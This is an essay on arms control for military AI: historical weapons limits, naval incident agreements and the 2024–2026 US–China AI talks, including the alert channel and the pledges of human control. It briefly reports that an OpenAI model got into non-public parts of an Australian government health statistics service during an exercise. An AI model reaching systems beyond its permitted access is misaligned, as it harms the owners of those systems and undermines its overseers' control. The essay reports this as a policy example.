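Incident rules are only one way to restrain a military technology. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) lists attempts to limit weapons or their uses in a table of 44 entries taken from Scharre's doctoral thesis. The entries range from ancient Hindu prohibitions on poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and include tacit restraint as well as treaties. Scharre and Lamberth count an attempt as a success if it restrained what states built, deployed or used, even with some violations.

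Judging by the table's labels, 24 attempts largely succeeded and 6 failed. Another 6 were short-lived or later collapsed, 5 had mixed results, and the outcome of 3 ancient ones is unknown. Scharre and Lamberth still call arms control the exception. The table leaves out weapons that nobody tried to limit, and some of its successes required countries to give up little, such as keeping weapons off the moon. It also counts limits on American and Russian nuclear forces as a success, but that entry includes New START, which expired in February 2026 without a successor.

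The criteria Scharre and Lamberth draw from these cases are more useful than the success rate. Governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, including whether it causes needless suffering, endangers civilians or could destabilize a crisis. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas but also far more useful, so governments banned gas and kept nuclear weapons.

Even when states want a limit, it has to be workable. The line must be clear, as "no gas" was, and states must be able to obey it and to see whether others do. It also helps if few states must agree. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany at first tried to bomb only military targets, but this broke down in 1940 after German bombers hit central London by mistake. Whether a promise was legally binding seems to have mattered little, while fear of retaliation in kind mattered a great deal. Scharre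 and Lamberth derived these criteria from the same history the criteria explain, so their fit with the past does not show that they predict the future.

Peacetime rules for autonomous ships meet the criteria fairly well. A navy gives up little by having its drones keep their distance, and both sides want to avoid a collision that sets off a crisis. The rules can specify a distance or a signal that other ships can observe, and only two governments need to agree at the start. Lamberth and Scharre describe such an agreement as "low hanging fruit".

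A limit on AI in the analysis of nuclear warnings has poor prospects, even though an error could start a nuclear war and few states have nuclear weapons. Officers may value the faster analysis, and it is hard to define how much software is too much. A government might still keep to the limit for its own safety, as with the pledges of human control over nuclear launch, but other governments could not inspect its systems to confirm that it had.

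Inspectors are unlikely to fill this gap soon. Wan, Tefera and colleagues reviewed 128 arms control treaties in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* and found 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Nearly 40 percent of the treaties had no oversight. An agreement that navies can check for themselves therefore has a better chance than one that needs inspectors.

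### Rules that failed at sea

Horowitz and Scharre also take ideas from prize law, the old European rules for captains who had to act far from their governments. They acknowledge that those rules broke down in the First World War. The rules allowed a warship to sink a merchant ship carrying enemy supplies only under certain conditions, and it had to warn the crew and get them to safety first. A submarine that surfaced to give the warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for the crew.

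German submarines followed the rules at first. Britain had begun arming merchant ships before the war, and it told the United States that these ships would "never fire unless first fired upon". But Scharre and Lamberth quote Britain's instructions to the captains, which were to fire on a submarine that was obviously pursuing them with hostile intent, even if it had not attacked.

In early 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone in which it might sink merchant ships without warning. Washington proposed mutual restraint, which Germany accepted and Britain refused. That May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. American protests led Germany to limit its attacks for a while, but it abandoned those limits in January 1917, and the United States soon entered the war. In the 1930s governments reaffirmed the rules against sinking merchant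 ships without warning, but the rules broke down again in the Second World War.

The rules failed because they required submarine crews to give up the concealment that kept them alive. An agreement requiring an underwater drone to broadcast its position would have the same flaw. The 1972 negotiators avoided the problem by leaving out submarine encounters and regulating peacetime conduct. A new agreement could do the same by starting with aircraft and surface ships.

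China presents a different difficulty because it already has agreements of this kind with the United States. The first, signed in January 1998, set up regular consultations on maritime safety. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, it borrowed from the 1972 agreement but left out the system of signals. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the American crew to land on Hainan Island, where China detained them.

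A 2014 memorandum added rules of behavior for encounters at sea and in the air, and a 2015 supplement covered encounters between aircraft. Dangerous incidents continued. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* near a disputed reef. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* argues that rules won't prevent such encounters without a political compromise.

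Part of the trouble is that the two governments disagree about whose waters these are, so a Chinese captain may think he is expelling an intruder where an American captain sees a right of passage. In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, Pedrozo also objects that a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover the Chinese law enforcement vessels and fishing trawlers that do much of the harassing. He notes that international collision rules now exist that did not in 1972, so a new agreement would add less.

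Chinese harassment is often deliberate, but so was much of the Soviet harassment that declined after 1972. China may have less to gain from mutual restraint than the Soviet Union did. Soviet and American ships shadowed each other across several oceans, and both navies suffered. Today, American ships patrol near China far more often than Chinese ships patrol near the United States.

The existing US–China rules also have gaps that matter for autonomous systems. Shugart finds that the 2014 memorandum appears to exclude uncrewed warships. The memorandum tells commanders not to shine lasers at people but doesn't mention blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its radio link. Amending it would be a modest and worthwhile step, although it would do more to prevent accidents than deliberate harassment.

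### Calls that Beijing does not take

A hotline for asking about a drone helps only if the other side answers. Shugart writes that Beijing has frequently rebuffed American efforts to restore military links, and that it treats such links as a reward for better behavior, while Washington thinks they are most useful when relations are worst. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China canceled several military dialogues, including the meetings under the 1998 agreement. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defense ministers.

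Beijing's reasoning is understandable from its own point of view. If American commanders are confident that a phone call can contain any accident, they may operate closer to the Chinese coast, and Shugart thinks Chinese officials deliberately keep the perceived risk high to discourage this. The same calculation could weaken the AI incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to start talking regularly before they need the channel.

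Even a message that gets through may be misunderstood. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team believed it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Regular meetings could help each side learn how the other reads its signals, as the annual naval reviews let American and Soviet officers do. Shugart, drawing on other scenario exercises, cautions that confidence-building measures may stop working altogether in a full-blown crisis.

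### How far the comparison goes

The 1972 agreement shows that two hostile navies can follow common rules for decades without inspectors. No one can say whether the rules prevented a war, because no one knows which collisions would have led to one. The agreement also doesn't show that China will act as the Soviet Union did. The US–China agreements are more direct evidence on that question, and they are more discouraging.

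Lonergan thinks that Cold War confidence-building can inform the US–China talks on AI, but that both the rivalry and the technology are different now. Beijing, for example, worries about AI partly as a threat to the Communist Party's rule. Chinese negotiators could therefore agree that AI is dangerous while thinking of that threat rather than of military systems such as drone ships.

The sharpest doubt about the Cold War model comes from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute that Horowitz has directed. In *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the institute doubts that governments can adapt superpower arms control to three nuclear peers. It names American concern about China's nuclear buildup as one of the main obstacles to extending New START, a treaty with Russia. If Washington wants enough weapons to deter Moscow and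 Beijing together, neither is likely to consider that number fair.

This objection is strong against treaties that count warheads but weak against incident rules. The American navy can have separate rules with Russia and China, and neither set depends on equal fleets. Perry World House itself sees more promise in measures on AI and nuclear weapons than in reviving the old treaties. It argues that how fast AI advances matters less than how fast militaries adopt it, so an agreement would not be obsolete within months. That argument is convincing for ships, which take years to build, but less so for software that an intelligence analyst can start using the day it is released.

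The idea has attracted some interest in China. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, publicly argued for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. China's record with India is better evidence than an article. The two countries' border agreements did not prevent deadly clashes in the Himalayas in 2020, but soldiers on both sides generally kept to a rule against using firearms. The rule was simple, and each side could see at once whether the other was obeying it. A ban on aiming weapons at each other's drones or jamming their control links would be almost as simple, though jamming is harder to detect than the use of a firearm.

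## What US–China talks have produced, and the case against them

American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI since 2024, so the analysts' case no longer has to rest on Cold War precedents alone. The two governments have produced broad statements and a promise to set up an alert channel, but they have said very little about how either would work.

### From Geneva to Washington

In November 2023 the two governments recognized a need for formal talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. One problem was that Washington sent technical experts to discuss military uses of AI, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent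 AI risks*. Their aims also seem to have differed. In the view of Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the meeting partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialized channel for managing AI risks.

The Geneva channel lapsed without a second round when the Trump administration replaced Biden's. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the lapse mainly to how the channel was staffed.

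Near the end of Biden's term, at a meeting in Lima in November 2024, he and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout quoted by Lonergan. Stokes and Remler of CNAS write that this took a year of "grinding diplomacy". Like the pledge that Horowitz and Scharre outlined, the one-sentence statement covers only the decision itself, and it does not specify how either government would keep the promise.

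Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. China raised AI as a possible area of cooperation, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth and nothing came of it. Before their next summit, in Beijing in May 2026, Stokes and Remler urged Trump to do more than reaffirm the nuclear pledge. They wanted working-level experts to settle what human control means in nuclear operations, and they wanted the talks to cover conventional weapons and questions such as what happens when an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target.

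The summit produced only an agreement between the two governments to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Zhu (2026) in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, published in the state-run China Daily. By then the two countries had gone two years without official talks on AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, called the gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing.

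Trump put his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in charge of the talks. Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the first meeting might settle some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model. On September 20, 2026, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

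Xi arrived in Washington three days later. After the visit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same two results in almost the same words, but with "AI" in place of "SI". The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). If American officials took "SI" to mean only the most advanced models, the channel would cover less than the Chinese wording suggests.

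The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting also includes the line "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan thinks this echoes the 2024 statement, but the new line doesn't mention any weapon.

### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, 2026, in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). He rejected global regulation of AI the same day (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). In September, he had publicly dismissed guardrails while his officials were discussing them with China (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

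The next day, Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Both quotations come from a Reuters story on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

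The two rules could treat a warship's automatic missile defense differently. The first would require a person to take part in each decision to fire, unless switching the system on counts as taking part. The second would probably allow the system, because shooting down a missile is hardly a major military action, though Bessent did not define "major". Being "involved" is also a weaker condition than the "control over the decision" that Biden and Xi affirmed for nuclear weapons, since an officer who glances at a list of targets and approves all of them is involved.

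China's account of the meeting does not confirm what Bessent said. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's version, but it could equally describe a rule about civilian chatbots, and the account does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

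If Beijing confirms it, this would be the first US–China understanding on AI in conventional war. Stokes and Remler had asked for one six months earlier. Until Beijing does, American commanders would be unwise to assume that their Chinese counterparts have received any such instruction.

### Who would call about a drone ship

The alert channel is the most concrete result so far, but the governments have left most of it undefined. Bessent said on November 10 that each government would use it to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own SI models. He gave no starting date (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)). Public statements also do not specify who would staff it, what counts as a serious incident or what a government should do after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert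 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

Bessent describes the channel as being for failures of AI models, so a collision between an American drone ship and a Chinese destroyer would fall outside it unless officials counted the drone ship's software as an AI model. The original American proposal may have been wider, since Lonergan says it covered AI-related national security incidents.

A model's failure could still start a military crisis. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If the service had belonged to the Chinese military, Beijing might well have suspected American intelligence. The channel would let Washington explain what had happened before China responded. But in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche points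 out that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to send a notice or how to react to one, so one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A drone collision would fit better under another agreement, which has received less attention. Xinhua's list of the September results ends with a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on "crisis communication and prevention" as soon as possible, but doesn't mention AI or autonomous systems in connection with it. If the memorandum only reopens telephone lines, officers could at least use them to ask about a drone. To adopt the rules on distance and signals that Horowitz and Scharre outlined, the militaries would have to include uncrewed craft in the text.

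The talks now have more senior backing than they had in Geneva, because Bessent is a cabinet member with direct access to Trump and He Lifeng is a vice premier. But both men mainly handle economic policy. The treasury secretary has no authority over the Navy, so he cannot settle how its drones should behave near a Chinese patrol. His department is also not an obvious choice to run the working-level nuclear talks that Stokes and Remler requested. Those talks appear neither in China's list of September results nor among the topics that Bessent announced for the November exchange.

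He did announce two other topics. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment "firmly in command". China's public summary listed neither. EconoTimes noted on November 17 that the governments had not announced a date for the exchange separate from the Shenzhen summit.

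Stokes and Remler had suggested starting from an existing text, the political declaration on the responsible military use of AI that the United States launched in 2023. It is a set of principles, not a treaty, and 54 other countries now support it. China did not endorse it at the time and probably has little wish to sign up to rules Washington wrote. But in a 2021 position paper that Lonergan quotes, Beijing warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. That concern is close enough to the American one that diplomats could perhaps turn it into a joint text under another name.

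### The case against agreements with Beijing

Other American analysts think the whole effort is a mistake. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the fullest argument in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, the research institute that published the article, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They believe that Washington and Beijing are competing over AI because they want incompatible world orders. They argue that an agreement about the technology would not address the cause of the rivalry, and that China would join one only if its leaders expected to come out ahead.

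Part of Dodge and Hochberg's case is about verification. Arms control inspectors count things, such as missiles in silos, but an AI model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. AI power depends on computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and they think none of these suits inspections or ceilings. They disclose in a footnote that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of the article from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.

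Critics of the talks argue that if Washington cannot keep track of physical hardware, it has no hope of checking what a foreign military does with software. They point to how badly the United States enforces its own rules on chips. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misstating where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 organizations trying to use restricted American chips through cloud services.

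This evidence also counts against the policy Dodge and Hochberg prefer, which is to deny China as much of the technology as possible through strict controls on hardware, cloud access, software and the movement of skilled people. They concede that today's enforcement is far too lax, but think proper controls could preserve much of the American advantage for closer to ten years than five. They may be right, but a government able to enforce all those controls could also verify some limits on large computing clusters.

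Their second argument is that only China would cheat. American companies would obey a treaty because American courts and agencies would enforce it, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. They compare the cheating they expect to Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and to the Soviet record on nuclear agreements. They also note that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. A few months earlier, China's premier had presented a plan for the global governance of AI.

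Supporters of talks accept part of this criticism. Stokes and Remler cite China's poor compliance with the 2015 US–China cybersecurity agreement, in which both governments promised not to hack for trade secrets for commercial gain. That deal required China to give up something profitable that it could do in secret. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions could also be broken in secret, because outsiders can't see whether an officer approved a strike. But a government has its own reason to use an alert channel, since it protects itself from retaliation by warning its rival about a runaway model.

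The third argument is that the United States could lose its advantage. China is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. Dodge and Hochberg add that shared governance can spread the technology it is meant to contain. Their example is Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. Some of the materials and trained people later ended up in weapons programs. They think Beijing's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would work similarly, giving China access to technology and influence over the rules.

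In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander took the more moderate position that the two governments should exchange technical practice in talks that do not resemble arms control. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods is similar. It avoids the problem of verification because neither side promises to limit anything, but of all the proposals it is the most likely to pass useful knowledge to China. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests beginning with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

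### Which objections apply to talks

Dodge and Hochberg do not discuss accidental war, and preventing it is the main reason the other analysts want talks. They argue against a treaty that would cap AI, and the verification argument is very strong against such a treaty. It also counts against Kimball's proposal for independent audits of nuclear operations. It has little force against a telephone line, which needs no inspectors, or against rules on how close a drone ship may come to another vessel, which any nearby crew can check.

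The argument about lost advantage also applies mostly to a treaty. Nothing agreed so far slows American development, and Trump has said that he won't allow strong regulation of SI. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, his administration further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Those restrictions are some evidence against the complaint, which Stokes and Remler attribute to critics, that diplomacy encourages accommodation, but a president who wants a trade deal may still soften his policy later to keep the meetings going. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs still unsettled.

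The complaint about Chinese cheating does apply to non-binding talks. Beijing could take credit for endorsing human control in public while ignoring it in private. It could also receive American alerts and never send any. One-sided alerts would do Washington little harm, because American companies already publish many of their models' failures, as OpenAI did with the Australian case. A false promise of human control is more dangerous if American planners come to rely on it.

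Stokes and Remler answer that the United States already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can press for responsible behavior without accepting new limits. This argument works well where Washington would follow the rule anyway, as with human control of nuclear launch. It works less well over time, because a future administration may want to loosen the policy, and having promised the same thing to Beijing would make that more awkward. Most of the analysts see this as an advantage, but Dodge and Hochberg would be right to call it a constraint.

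Stokes and Remler also argue that talks can strengthen deterrence by letting American officials tell Beijing how the United States would respond to particular acts. For example, an officer could explain that the Navy would treat jamming a drone ship's control link as interference with the ship itself. Dodge and Hochberg do not address this use of diplomacy, and their objections to treaties hardly apply to it. But the warning would have to come from someone who speaks for the armed forces and reach someone in China's military who can act on it. Talks under the planned military memorandum would suit that much better than a dialogue run by the Treasury.
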